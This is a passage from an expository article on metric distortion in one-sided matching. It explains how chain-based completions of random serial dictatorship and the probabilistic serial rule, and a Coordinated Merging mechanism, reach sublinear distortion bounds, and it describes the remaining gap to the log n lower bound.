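The mechanism thus interferes with very few of RSD's turns, although one chain can move many agents. For a town of ordinary size the improvement is modest, and all these figures are still far too large to give a school office a useful guarantee. However, the mechanism's distortion grows more slowly with n. RSD's worst-case distortion is close to n, so a better analysis of RSD alone could not have given this result.

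The same completion works for the probabilistic serial rule, where agents eat their favourite items at equal speed. The agents stop eating at time 1 − k/n, and the chains then move fractions of items. On the four-agent line with the same clusters, if the agents stop at time 3/4, each still needs a quarter of an item.

- The agent at 8 eats the rest of the item at 8.
- The agents at 1 and 2 each take a quarter of the item at −ε.
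- The agent at 4 takes a quarter of the item at 4 from the agent at 2, who replaces it with another quarter of the item at −ε.

The expected total distance is 2, compared with about 4 if the agents had kept eating to the end. For a suitable k, the distortion is again of order n^0.79.

Converting either version with thin matchings gives a deterministic mechanism with distortion of order n^0.79 times logarithmic factors. The best bound for deterministic mechanisms therefore fell from order n² to sublinear in less than a year.

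The argument for RSD's truthfulness does not apply to the new mechanism, because an agent can lose an item to a chain and the lists also determine the clusters in which agents look for replacements. Charikar and colleagues leave open whether a mechanism can achieve the lower distortion and still be truthful or envy-free, at least approximately.

### Merging many clusters at once

Charikar and colleagues also give a mechanism that doesn't use RSD. They suspected that RepMatch wastes information, since it uses only the representatives' lists and hands out the items within a cluster arbitrarily. Their alternative, Coordinated Merging, draws a graph in which two clusters are neighbours if their claims overlap. It then picks a random set S of clusters, no two of them neighbours, to which essentially no other cluster can be added. A biased coin then decides between two steps. In the first, the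 clusters in S receive the items they claim, or sometimes a single cluster outside S does. In the second, the clusters share out the contested items at random, and those that still need items merge into neighbours in S. Both steps reduce the number of clusters, the first by more when S is large and the second by more when S is small, and the mechanism then repeats. Its distortion is at most 2n^0.951 − 1, which is below n only for more than about 1.3 million agents, but it shows that clusters alone, without turn-taking, are enough for a sublinear bound.

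### The remaining gap

The lower bound for all mechanisms is still of order log n, so the best possible distortion lies between log n and n^0.79. For a million agents, that means between 21 and about 154,500. No later paper seems to have narrowed the gap by early December 2026.

Better clusters alone would not lower the upper bound below √n. Even if the total width W were always within a constant factor of OPT, balancing n/k against k would still give √n. To get below that, a mechanism would also need to match the first n − k agents at lower cost, or complete the matching at a cost that does not grow in proportion to k.

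Charikar and colleagues suggest testing the mechanisms on real assignments, such as reviewers to conference papers. A cluster there might be a research community and the papers in its field. Data from past conferences could show how large such clusters are and whether reviewers get papers they want.
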